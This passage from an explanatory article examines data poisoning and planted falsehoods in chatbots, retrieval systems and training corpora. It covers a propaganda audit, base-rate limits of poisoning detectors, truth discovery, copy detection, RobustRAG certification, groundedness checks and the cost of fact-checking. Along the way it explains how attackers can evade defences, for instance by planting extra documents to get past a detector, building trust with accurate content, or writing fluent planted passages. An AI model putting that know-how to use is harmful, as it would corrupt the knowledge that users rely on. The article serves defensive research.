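or about 8 percentage points. Two chatbots could easily score 10 points apart by chance. The real uncertainty is larger, since each story supplied two questions and a chatbot that knows the story will tend to get both right.

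The researchers also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, counting only complete failures to challenge the false story. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Although this standard was lenient to search engines, the chatbots still failed less often. AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries performed best, followed by DuckDuckGo's and then Microsoft Bing's.

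Google objected that the questions were rare and did not represent normal use, and that many failed answers contained useful context. The first objection is fair if the aim is to estimate how often a typical user sees propaganda. But a planted claim has the best chance of succeeding on rare questions, as the hot dog page showed, so an audit of popular questions could miss the problem. Repeating the audit with the same questions would be less informative because companies had already changed some answers. Bing, for instance, stopped producing summaries for the failed queries that NPR had shared with Microsoft.

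### Campaigns or gaps in coverage

A chatbot may repeat state propaganda because the campaign succeeded in targeting it, or because the chatbot found little else on the question. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found evidence for the second explanation in a working paper described by NPR. AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

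An assistant can end up reading a larger share of questionable pages when few reliable pages cover a question. If there are ten questionable pages and the assistant picks at random, on average 17% of the pages it reads are questionable when there are also 50 reliable ones, and 83% when there are only two. Real search engines do not choose at random, and a good ranking would favour the reliable pages, but it cannot help if nobody has written an accurate page.

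The audit offers some support for this explanation. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise. The monastery is a World Heritage Site, so reliable news about the attack was presumably easy to find. AI answers also linked to state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines did. If campaigns had found a way to make chatbots favor their pages, AI answers should have linked to those pages more often than search engines did.

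Claude's results are harder to interpret. State-aligned sources appeared more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in answers that succeeded. The sources may have misled the model, or it may have failed on questions where it could find few better sources. Comparing answers to the same question with and without the state-aligned pages would distinguish between these explanations.

The explanations are compatible, because a campaign can create the gap that it fills. If someone invents an event, no reliable source will have written about it until a fact-checker takes an interest, so the false claim only has to appear first. This was true of Germain's championship and the story about Ukrainian soldiers in France. A planted claim about an established fact has to outrank or outnumber existing text. The methane claim, for example, competes with accurate accounts that researchers have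 published of how Roman concrete heals.

Even when accurate reporting is scarce, an assistant can sometimes cast doubt on a false claim by identifying its likely source. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT answered that the reported numbers appeared to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than from audited data.

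The audit provides little evidence about training, since all six chatbots could search the web and many of the stories were only months old. However, NPR reports a finding by Wack and other researchers that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. This is the reverse of poisoning, because a modest amount of accurate text fills a gap before anyone asks about the topic.

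A study in Nature by researchers at the University of Oregon, Purdue University and other institutions found that models answered questions about China's government and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. The pattern also held for other countries with little media freedom. Training text is the probable cause, because a government that controls most of a country's media also shapes much of the text available in that country's language. The effect concerns general favourability rather than one planted claim, and it took years of output from an entire media system, written mainly for human readers.

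The reassuring part of the audit may not fully apply to other languages, because all of its questions were in English, the language with the most competing text. Graf and colleagues warn that a planted claim could more easily make up a large share of the available text in a language with fewer web pages. A chatbot that rejects a false story in English might still repeat it in a smaller language. In one test by Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, however, the only existing correction of a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and the chatbot found it and summarised it in English.

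## What probability theory says about finding rare falsehoods

The chatbot in Caulfield's test found the Turkish correction because someone had asked about one particular conspiracy theory. A developer who wants to keep planted claims out of a training corpus has no such question to start from and must search the whole corpus. Poisoned documents are so rare in a large corpus that most of the documents even a good detector flags will be harmless. Comparing documents with one another works only if enough accurate text exists and its authors did not all copy the same source.

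### Why most alarms are false

Precision, the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, depends on three numbers. Let π be the prevalence, meaning the share of all documents that are poisoned, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. In a collection of N documents, a detector correctly flags N·π·r documents and wrongly flags N·(1 − π)·f. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

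Suppose that a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and that a detector has a recall of 92% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Then:

correct flags = 250 × 0.92 = 230

false alarms = 999,999,750 × 0.01 ≈ 10 million

The precision is about 0.0023%, or one poisoned document in every 43,500 flagged. A reviewer who read one flagged document a minute, day and night, would need about a month to reach the first poisoned one.

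The same result is easier to see in odds. Before the check, the odds that a given document is poisoned are 1 to 4 million. A flag multiplies those odds by r/f, which is 92 here, raising them to only about 1 to 43,500. Perfect recall would add only 20 correct flags. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 4.3 million.

Intrusion detection in computer security has the same problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considered a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them caused by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to stop responding to them.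 *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most such detectors still had false-positive rates of around one in 100. The poisoned documents in the example above are 80 times rarer than the intruders' log records in Axelsson's network.

Low precision matters most if someone has to read the flagged documents or accuse their authors. A developer could instead delete them all unread. In the example, that would remove 1% of the corpus and leave 20 poisoned documents, and even 100 were too few to plant a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The Olmo 3 team discarded a far larger share of its web pages for other reasons. But an attacker who knew the detector's recall could plant 3,125 documents and expect 250 to get through. A detector of false claims will also probably make many of its mistakes on true claims that sound surprising, such as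 first reports of a discovery, and few other documents could replace those.

A second detector would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Running another detector of the same quality on the flagged documents would leave about 212 poisoned documents and 100,000 false alarms. A third would leave 195 poisoned documents and 1,000 false alarms, and a fourth would leave 179 and 10. In practice the mistakes will overlap, since two detectors that both treat unusual claims as suspicious will flag many of the same harmless pages.

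### Checking less text

Precision improves quickly if the detector can skip documents that are unlikely to be poisoned. The table uses the same detector and assumes that all 250 poisoned documents are in the part the detector checks. The sizes of the parts are invented.

| Text checked | Documents | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 1 billion | 230 | 10 million | 0.0023% |
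| Only text added since the last version | 10 million | 230 | 100,000 | 0.23% |
| Only one field, such as building materials | 1 million | 230 | 10,000 | 2.2% |
| Only one topic, such as Roman concrete | 10,000 | 230 | 98 | 70% |

If the developer checks only one topic, a small team could read every flagged document in a few days, but this assumes the developer picked the right topic. A developer who checked 1,000 topics of the same size because any of them might be the target would again have 10 million documents to check and 100,000 false alarms. Checking only new text has a similar weakness, since it misses anything planted before the last version. The false-positive rate may also rise on a narrow topic, where some harmless pages repeat the false claim to correct it.

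Retrieval narrows the text automatically, because the user's question selects the topic. If one of ten retrieved passages is poisoned, the prevalence is 10% and the detector's precision is 91%. For most questions, none of the retrieved passages will be poisoned, but the detector still has to check them. With a false-positive rate of 1% per passage, it would flag at least one harmless passage for nearly one in ten of these questions (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%).

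### Counting independent sources

Instead of judging each document alone, a system can collect several answers to the same question and take the most common one. Suppose there are two possible answers and five independent sources, each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 ≈ 0.84

The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time, more often than any one source, and with eleven such sources it is right 92% of the time. This is an example of a jury theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the first came from the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 and made simple assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. Competence here means being right more than half the time. If the five sources were each right only 30% of the time, the majority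 would be right 16% of the time, and adding more such sources would lower that percentage.

Copying breaks the assumption of independence. If someone adds six copies of the methane claim to the five sources, methane has at least six votes and carbon dioxide has at most five. The majority is then wrong every time, even when all five original sources are right.

Even honest sources are rarely independent. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that voters' independence is in fundamental tension with their competence. For example, ten encyclopaedia articles on Roman concrete may all be good because their writers read the same few papers, but an error in one of those papers could then appear in all ten. Ten matching articles are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be, even when nobody has planted anything.

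### Estimating which sources to trust

A plain vote also ignores that some sources are more reliable than others. *Truth discovery* methods estimate the reliability of sources and the truth of their claims together (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015, *A Survey on Truth Discovery*).

If the reliabilities are already known, the best weights have a simple form. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with the proof in 1982. For independent sources and two answers that are equally likely in advance, the vote with the lowest chance of error gives each source the weight

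w = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the source is right. A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight. Suppose that one source with a reliability of 90% names carbon dioxide and three sources at 60% name methane:

carbon dioxide: log(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.20

methane: 3 × log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 1.22

Carbon dioxide is still the more likely answer, with a probability of about 73%, even though three sources contradict it and only one supports it. Six sources with 60% accuracy would have a total weight of 2.43 and would outweigh the better source.

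This result depends on there being only two possible answers. If a question has n possible wrong answers, independent sources will rarely make the same mistake, so agreement between them is stronger evidence. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) therefore gives each source the weight log(nA / (1 − A)), where A is the source's accuracy. With ten possible wrong gases, the 90% source has a weight of 4.5 and the three 60% sources have a total of 8.1, so the method selects methane. That is the correct conclusion if the sources are honest and independent. But if an attacker publishes the same wrong gas on three sites, the method gives their agreement the same weight even though the sites are not independent.

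Reliabilities are usually unknown, which creates a circular problem. A source is reliable if its claims are true, and a claim is probably true if reliable sources make it. The standard solution is to start with a guess and improve it in rounds:

1. Give every source the same accuracy, for example 80%.
2. Use the sources' weights to compute the probability of each competing answer.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gives.
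4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the accuracies stop changing.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava illustrate the idea with three sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. A plain vote gives the right employer for four of them, but all three sources disagree about the fifth, Carey. On the other four, one source agrees with the majority every time, another three times and the last twice. The most accurate source therefore gets the most weight, and its answer for Carey, which is correct, breaks the tie.

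Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) applied this method to the web at Google in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. Their software extracted 2.8 billion statements, such as a person's nationality, from more than two billion pages. Extraction software often misreads pages, so the team added a second layer to the model to estimate whether a page really makes the statement. Without it, the software's mistakes could lower an accurate page's score. The team examined 100 high-scoring websites and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 ranked highly on PageRank, Google's measure of popularity based on links to a page.

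The method needs several statements from each source, and most pages supply too few. The software found fewer than five on 74% of pages, and the team could score only 119 million pages, about 6% of the total. Berend and Kontorovich explain that small samples are a problem because a source that was right in its only test has an estimated reliability of 100%, and the formula gives it infinite weight. They analyse a more cautious weight for such cases, the estimated reliability minus one half, but it gives a single excellent source much less influence. In the example with two answers, the 90% source would outweigh the three 60% sources by only 0.4 to 0.3.

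*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) adapts truth discovery to retrieval. Its system answers a set of test questions separately from each source's documents and discards answers that do not follow from those documents. It then gives more weight to sources whose remaining answers match the weighted majority. The operator has to decide whether a source is a single social media account, a whole news site or something in between, and a person with six accounts gets six votes if each account counts separately.

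A patient attacker could also earn a high weight. A site with 99 accurate statements and one planted claim is 99% accurate, which gives it a weight of 4.6 on a question with two answers. That is more than the combined weight of two independent sources that are each 90% accurate.

### Detecting copies

Copies can do more damage to truth discovery than to a plain vote. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava add to their example two sources that copy from the least accurate of the original three. The copied answers win the vote for three of the five researchers. If the algorithm then scores the sources against these results, the source that was copied agrees with the majority on all five, while the only fully correct source agrees on two. The next round would give the wrong answers more weight.

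To prevent this, the team looks for copying from the first round, and its main clue is shared mistakes. Two good sources will often agree on the truth without any contact, but they will rarely make the same mistake. Suppose that two sources each have an accuracy of 80%, that there are ten possible wrong answers, and that a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other source. The probabilities of agreement on one question are:

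| | If independent | If one copies the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true answer | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Same false answer | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |

One shared false answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 40, while one shared true answer barely changes them. The algorithm then reduces each source's weight according to the probability that it copied the answer. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) adds that if a source is much less accurate on the material it shares with another source than on the rest of its content, it has probably copied the shared part.

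Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava tested the method on author lists for 1,263 computer science books from 877 online bookshops. They checked the results for 100 books against the covers. A plain vote gave the correct list for 71% of them. Accounting for the shops' accuracy raised this to 79%, accounting for copying instead raised it to 83%, and accounting for both raised it to 87%. Copying was the larger problem, even though the shops presumably weren't trying to deceive anyone.

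Planted claims are harder to catch this way. The bookshop analysis looked for copying between shops that had at least ten books in common, but an attacker can put the same false claim on many sites and surround it with different, accurate text on each, so that any two sites share only one mistake. The algorithm also has to assign the shared answer a low probability of being true. If it already assigns methane the higher probability, the agreement looks like two good sources that both found the truth, and the ratio is 1.2 instead of 40. Scale was also an obstacle, since *Knowledge-Based Trust* described copy detection across billions of web sources as an open problem.

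### A guarantee for separate passages

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a retrieval method that limits the influence of poisoned passages without identifying them. An ordinary system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, where a single false passage can affect how the model reads the others. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the results, so each poisoned passage can corrupt only one of the separate answers.

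The guarantee is easiest to state for multiple-choice questions, where combining the answers means taking a majority vote. Suppose the system retrieves k passages, and an attacker controls k′ of them. The poisoned passages push out the k′ lowest-ranked clean ones, which leaves k − k′ clean passages. The attacker can do no worse than give all k′ votes to the runner-up. The winner among the clean passages is therefore certain to remain the winner if

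votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > k′

where the votes come only from the k − k′ clean passages. The condition holds whatever the poisoned passages contain and wherever they rank, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. With ten retrieved passages, the limits are as follows.

| Poisoned passages | Clean passages left | Smallest lead that guarantees the result | Largest possible lead |
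|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

With five poisoned passages, the clean ones cannot get the necessary lead even if they all agree. In general, the guarantee is impossible once half the passages are poisoned, and it usually fails earlier because some clean passages do not answer the question. It would have given no protection in the main PoisonedRAG experiments, where planted passages could fill all five places.

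The guarantee also protects the answer the clean passages favour, even if it is wrong. Xiang and colleagues therefore count a question as certified only if that answer is correct. With one poisoned passage among ten from Google Search, they certified 69% to 71% of 100 multiple-choice questions, depending on the model. Without an attack, the same system answered about 80% correctly.

A simple vote fails for free-text answers because it would count "Everest" and "Mount Everest" as different answers. One version of RobustRAG counts keywords across the separate answers and gives the model only the frequent ones. Another version adds up the models' probabilities for each next token. The share of certified questions fell to between 26% and 38%.

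An operator cannot check the condition for a live question, because nobody knows how many of the passages are poisoned. The certified figures come from tests where the researchers knew the correct answer and started with passages they treated as clean. The method also separates the passages and so cannot combine them, which means it would struggle with tasks like those in *DRNOISE*, where no single document contains the true answer. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer.

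Other defences that rely on agreement have a similar limit, but where it lies can depend on how they measure agreement. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) scores each passage by its consistency with all the retrieved text. That score begins to favour poisoned passages once they supply most of the tokens, so a few long false passages can outweigh a larger number of short accurate ones.

The same idea can in principle protect training. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses a method that splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their outputs by vote, so one poisoned document can corrupt only one model. But 250 documents could corrupt 250 models, so even if all the clean models gave the same output, the guarantee would require at least 501 models, each trained on about a five-hundredth of the data. For a large language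 model, that would probably reduce quality far more than the poisoned documents would.

### A new claim with no other text

Suppose that a single web page reports an unknown mineral in a newly excavated Roman harbour wall, and that no other document mentions the wall. With one source of accuracy A and n possible wrong answers that nobody has proposed, the formula from *Data Fusion* gives

P(claim is true) = [nA / (1 − A)] / [nA / (1 − A) + n] = A

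When a claim appears on only one page, comparing documents doesn't help, and the probability that the claim is true equals the accuracy of its source. If the source has no other pages, its accuracy is unknown. Starting from the usual guess of 80%, the algorithm gives the claim a probability of 80%, averages the probabilities of the page's claims and gets 80% again, however many rounds it runs. *Knowledge-Based Trust* can leave out sources whose accuracy never moves from the starting value, but this excludes true discoveries as well as made-up claims.

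RobustRAG cannot help either, because its guarantee requires clean passages that contain the answer. If the system retrieves the page about the wall and nine unrelated pages, the model answers "I don't know" nine times and names the mineral once. The keyword version ignores the nine non-answers, and with the settings Xiang and colleagues used for short answers, it keeps a keyword that appears only in the one remaining response. The system would repeat the claim whether or not it was true.

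*RAGuard* (2026), a defence against false passages in retrieval, explicitly assumes that a correct document exists somewhere in the collection. This assumption is reasonable for an established fact, such as how Roman concrete heals. But an honest first report about the harbour wall and a fabricated one could be identical word for word. More pages repeating the report would not help tell them apart, but an independent analysis of a sample from the wall would.

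## Tests of checking documents against trusted references

Like a laboratory analysis of the harbour wall, a reference check uses evidence from outside the document collection, such as an encyclopaedia, a database or the research literature. Reference checks are slow and expensive, so people and models often judge a document only by how it reads and what they already know. Many retrieval products include a groundedness check, which is easy to confuse with a reference check but cannot detect a false document.

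### Faithful to a false page

One common groundedness check, described in *GSAR* (2026), splits an answer into single statements and has a language model calculate

groundedness = statements supported by the retrieved text ÷ all statements

Suppose an assistant fetches the planted page about Roman concrete and answers that the concrete absorbs methane, that the methane turns into crystals and that the crystals seal cracks. The page supports all three statements, so the answer scores 100%. If the assistant had ignored the page and correctly named carbon dioxide as the gas, the check would have found no support for that claim on the page and given the better answer a lower score.

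Developers sometimes describe this check as a test of truth. *From Norms to Indicators (N2I-RAG)* (2026) presents a system for answering legal questions and introduces its groundedness component as a check of "factual reliability", but the component only links each statement to a retrieved passage. That may be enough for a closed collection of official laws, but it isn't enough for a collection that outsiders can add to.

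A grounded answer can be wrong even when nobody has planted false claims. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested systems that answer questions about long conversations. In one system, 82.3% of answers were fully grounded, but only 73.6% were both grounded and correct, so about one in ten grounded answers was wrong.

### Judging a document on its own

The annotators' ratings in Qian's tests are the best evidence on how well human readers judge single documents. Ten annotators rated 600 documents on scales from 1 to 5, and a document counted as flagged if its combined suspiciousness rating was at least 4.

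| Kind of document | Fluency | Apparent plausibility | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.52 | 4.38 | 7.3% |
| Qian's fluent planted passages | 4.03 | 3.71 | 14.7% |
| PoisonedRAG passages | 2.83 | 3.12 | 56.7% |
| Passages from an older attack that ignored fluency | 1.87 | 2.31 | 83.3% |

The annotators wrongly flagged 7.3% of the unplanted passages. A flag multiplied the odds that a passage was planted by about 11 for the crudest kind, but only by 2 for the fluent kind. The figure for the fluent kind comes from only 22 flagged planted passages and 11 flagged unplanted ones. The annotators rated how suspicious a text seemed, not whether its claim was true. Qian had altered the wording of the planted passages to make them easier to retrieve, which probably left traces that annotators could notice. A plainly written planted page about methane and concrete might seem no more suspicious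 than an ordinary one.

Software that measures fluency did no better. Qian set a perplexity limit that about 95% of ordinary passages met. A separate check with the same limit caught 94.2% of the passages from a less fluent attack, but only 8.7% of Qian's.

Language models are often good at recognising machine-written text, but this does not protect them during training. Slocum and colleagues asked their original Llama model to rate how machine-generated a sample of the synthetic documents looked. It rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. The team then began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked, the models easily recognised these documents as untrustworthy, but training on them still implanted the claims about as well as before, except for the egregious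 ones. Developers should therefore remove suspect documents, since adding a warning may achieve little.

Removing everything that looks machine-written would be a crude solution, because developers use a lot of synthetic text on purpose. Synthetic textbooks, lecture notes and lessons make up 19% of the corpus for *Limite 1B* (2026), a small mathematical model.

An earlier model used as the filter may also miss a false claim that was planted in its own training data. Slocum and colleagues' finetuned models usually overlooked the planted error in a text, and they rated the synthetic documents on the subject they were finetuned on as more realistic than the original model did. They rated the documents for some plausible claims, such as the false result of the Kansas abortion vote, as more realistic than ordinary web pages. A developer who uses such models to clean the next corpus may therefore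 keep the documents that support the planted claim.

Even a model that has not trained on the false claim misses many errors when it has no reference. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) changed names, dates, numbers and units in Japanese newspaper articles to imitate errors that the newspaper Nikkei had published and later corrected. GPT-5.4 then had to mark the wrong words using only its own knowledge. Of the words it marked, 78.7% were wrong, but it found only 38.8% of all the wrong words.

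The model did best on errors that the surrounding text gave away. Changes of unit were also fairly easy, such as a record human body weight given as 635 grams instead of 635 kilograms. Errors that required outside knowledge were much harder. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 52.0% on the artificial errors but only 16.9% on 147 errors from real corrections. Precision would also be far lower than 78.7% in a real corpus, because only 100 of the 1,200 artificial test articles had no changed words.

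A single-document check also finds many honest mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker for published AI papers. It flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. In a separate test, it found 60.0% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had inserted, and 55.9% of those in running text. But the 60 papers averaged more than four confirmed mistakes each, so a filter that rejected every document with an error would probably reject most of the literature.

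The term "false-positive rate" can hide this problem. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) defines it as the share of a system's flags on unaltered papers that a panel judged clearly false, and most systems stayed below 10%. GPT-5.5, for example, raised 131 flags on 15 unaltered machine-learning papers, and the panel judged 12 of those flags clearly false, a rate of 9%. But GPT-5.5 averaged nearly nine flags per paper, many of them general criticisms, so it probably flagged close to 100% of these harmless documents.

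### Checking claim by claim

Most automatic fact-checkers split a text into claims, search for evidence on each one, judge the claim against the evidence and combine the results. *ElementCheck* (2026) summarises this pattern for several well-known tools. The usual verdicts are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", which come from FEVER, a benchmark of 185,445 claims based on Wikipedia. Checking the planted page against a good paper on Roman concrete would produce results like these.

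| Claim on the planted page | Evidence in the reference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Roman concrete can mend its own cracks | Describes this process | Supported |
| It does so by absorbing methane | Names carbon dioxide | Refuted |
| The new crystals are calcium methanoate | Identifies calcite | Refuted |
| The crystals help the concrete last for centuries | Reports the same effect of calcite | Supported |

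The last verdict is debatable, because "the crystals" refers to different minerals on the planted page and in the reference. A checker that completely separates the claims may lose track of which mineral the sentence describes and mark it as true.

Many of these tools were built to score the factual accuracy of a long answer, so they report an average over its claims. An average is unsuitable for finding planted claims, because a long article with one false claim among 23 would still score 96%. A detector has to flag the whole document if it finds a single refuted claim, but then its own mistakes accumulate. If it wrongly rejects a true claim with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless document with n claims is

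1 − (1 − f)^n

With 23 claims, a rate of 1% per claim becomes 21% per document, and a rate of 5% becomes 69%.

False-alarm rates of around 5% per claim are realistic. *AtomCite* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a cited page supports the claim that cites it. The method with the fewest false alarms rejected between 5.4% and 12.3% of supported claims, depending on the model. Those figures include claims for which the checker found no support, so a detector that reacted only to outright contradictions would probably raise fewer false alarms, but it would miss any planted claim that the reference doesn't mention.

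*PremiseCheck* (2026) checks reviewers' comments on a research paper against the paper itself, which usually contains the evidence needed. In one set of reviews, 4.8% of the comments contained a factual error. Among the 5% of comments that the method found most suspicious, roughly 10% to 14% contained an error, two to three times the rate in a random selection. Checking each premise of a comment separately helped, since GPT-5.5 did little better than chance when it judged each comment as a whole. Even with such a good reference, most flagged comments were correct, and planted documents in a training corpus are far rarer than errors in these reviews.

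### A knowledge graph for medicine

The reference can also be a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a link from a drug to a disease it treats. Alber and colleagues, who showed that a small amount of medical misinformation makes a model more harmful, used biomedical knowledge graphs to screen models' output. Their screen caught 91.9% of harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7%.

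These two figures imply a precision. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Solving for P, and taking the 91.9% as the recall, gives

P = F1 · R / (2R − F1) = 0.857 × 0.919 / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

About one flag in five was therefore a false alarm. That would be tolerable for a warning to a doctor, but the precision depends on how much of the tested content was harmful. The same two figures would imply a false-positive rate of about 23% if half the content was harmful, and about 2.5% if a tenth was. If harmful answers were much rarer in a hospital than in the test, most flags there could be wrong.

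The screen examined models' outputs, not their training documents. A company using it has to check only the answers it gives to users, and the screen can catch false claims from either training or retrieval. But a false claim learned in training stays in the model's weights, where it can influence answers that the screen cannot judge. The result also does not show that the method would find a planted article among millions of medical web pages, where text is longer and more varied and most claims may have no matching link in the graph.

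Medicine is unusually well suited to this kind of checking because researchers have spent decades building databases of drugs, diseases and genes, and few other fields have anything comparable. To catch the methane claim, a graph would need a link between Roman concrete and carbon dioxide, and a rule that the process uses no other gas. Without that rule, the claim would look like a fact missing from the graph rather than a contradiction of it.

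### The cost of checking a corpus

Checking a false article costs far more than generating it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) measured the cost of generating false articles with models and estimated the cost of checking them with a fact-checking agent. The cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, while checking it cost an estimated 20 cents or more. On average, web searches made up about two-thirds of the checking cost.

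Other estimates are consistent with this. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) put the cost of comparing one citation with its source at 1.1 to 1.2 cents. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026), a fact-checking system for claims with images, spent 1.3 cents per claim on its language model alone. Checking also takes time. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that an earlier tool, VeriScore, extracted 23 claims from a typical answer of 14 sentences and needed about 60 calls to models and search engines to check them, which took around 100 seconds. At 1.2 cents per claim, checking all 23 would cost about 28 cents.

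The Olmo 3 team had 9.7 billion web documents left after removing duplicates. At 20 cents each, checking them all would cost about $1.9 billion. Model prices will probably fall, and a developer could save money by checking each repeated claim only once. But the high cost explains why developers have used much cheaper substitutes.

Developers usually filter text for quality instead of checking it against references. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied pages from tools that website owners use to trap or mislead AI crawlers. It found one such page among more than 443 million documents from FineWeb, a public training dataset. In its tests of common filters, texts from published poisoning attacks got through almost as often as similar clean texts. It concludes that developers need to check whether content is correct or where it came from.

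*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) comes closest to rating a whole corpus for correctness. Its developer, Essential AI, trained a classifier with 500 million parameters to label 23.6 billion web documents in twelve categories, including "technical correctness". This took about 90,000 hours of processor time, or roughly 0.014 seconds per document. The classifier had learned to imitate a larger model's labels and consulted no outside source. A model that small can store relatively few facts, so its label probably depends more on whether a text looks competent, as the methane article would, than on whether its claims are true.

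Larger classifiers are more accurate but quickly come to need far more compute. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, estimates that running a classifier with 8 billion parameters over its whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. The developers first narrowed the selection with filters that needed less compute, which reduced the total more than tenfold and kept about 95% of the relevant documents. A similar cascade of filters could reserve full reference checks for a small share of a corpus. However, this one selected documents that were useful for learning facts and did not check whether the facts were true, so it might select a planted article full of precise details.

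In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash read part of a large pretraining corpus and count the reasoning steps, invalid steps and incorrect factual claims in each document, without looking anything up. An AI agent then searched for which document-selection rules produced the best small model, measured by how well it predicted unseen text from the same corpus. On this measure, where lower is better, random selection scored 0.9518. The best rule based on the three counts scored 0.9502, and the best rule based only on each document's predictability scored 0.9504.

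That difference is well within the random variation between runs, and the test did not separate factual errors from the other two counts. The measure is also a poor guide to truth, because a model scores well by predicting whatever the corpus contains. Removing a few fluent falsehoods would hardly change its score, so a developer who optimises only for such scores has little reason to pay for fact-checking.

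Checking a sample of documents is practical and can reveal a source that is bad throughout. *Limite 1B* drew random documents from each source and had a model look for clear logical or mathematical errors. For documents with questions and answers, the model also worked out each answer again and compared the results. But if 250 poisoned documents are spread over a corpus of a billion, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 0.025% chance of containing any.

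A stricter check does not always produce a more accurate model. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared filtering finetuning data against external documents with filtering it by the model's own judgement of what was true. The data filtered by the model contained fewer claims that the documents supported, yet training on it led to more factual answers. The experiment used no planted claims, and a model's own judgement is least useful where its knowledge is limited or already wrong. The result is a reason to test the trained model as well as the data.

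Reference checks cost much less for smaller collections. At 20 cents per document, checking a million documents for continued pretraining in one field would cost $200,000, and checking a company's collection of 10,000 documents would cost $2,000. An assistant could also check only the few passages it retrieves for a question, although a 100-second wait would be too long for most users.

### Claims missing from the reference

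A checker can label a claim "refuted" only if its reference covers the subject. An encyclopaedia from 2024 would neither support nor contradict Slocum and colleagues' claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. The checker must then decide whether to accept claims labelled "not enough information". Accepting them lets an attacker plant invented claims about anything the reference doesn't cover, but rejecting them removes the first reports of real events and discoveries.

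*FineVerify* (2026) compared three ways of scoring missing evidence in a system that checks possible answers to difficult search questions. With GPT-5-mini on one benchmark, accuracy was 60.5% when missing evidence counted against an answer, 61.0% when it counted as half support and 50.5% when it counted as full support. Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern with smaller differences. Counting missing evidence against an answer barely reduced accuracy in these tests, probably because the benchmarks use questions whose answers can be found. It would reduce accuracy much more on web text, which contains many true statements about small companies, local events and new research that no reference covers.

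A developer could ask human experts to check claims that the trusted references don't cover, but attackers can choose the subjects that are hardest to check. These subjects often have little competing text, and false claims about them also seem easier to plant.

### Outdated references

A reference can contain an error that its publisher has since corrected. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) compared official corrections with several public training datasets. In a dataset of European Union law, 1,989 of 2,082 testable errors (95.5%) were still uncorrected. For example, the French version of one directive gave the minimum period for keeping certain records as one year, which the official correction changed to two. A checker that used the original publication would mark one year as supported and two years as refuted.

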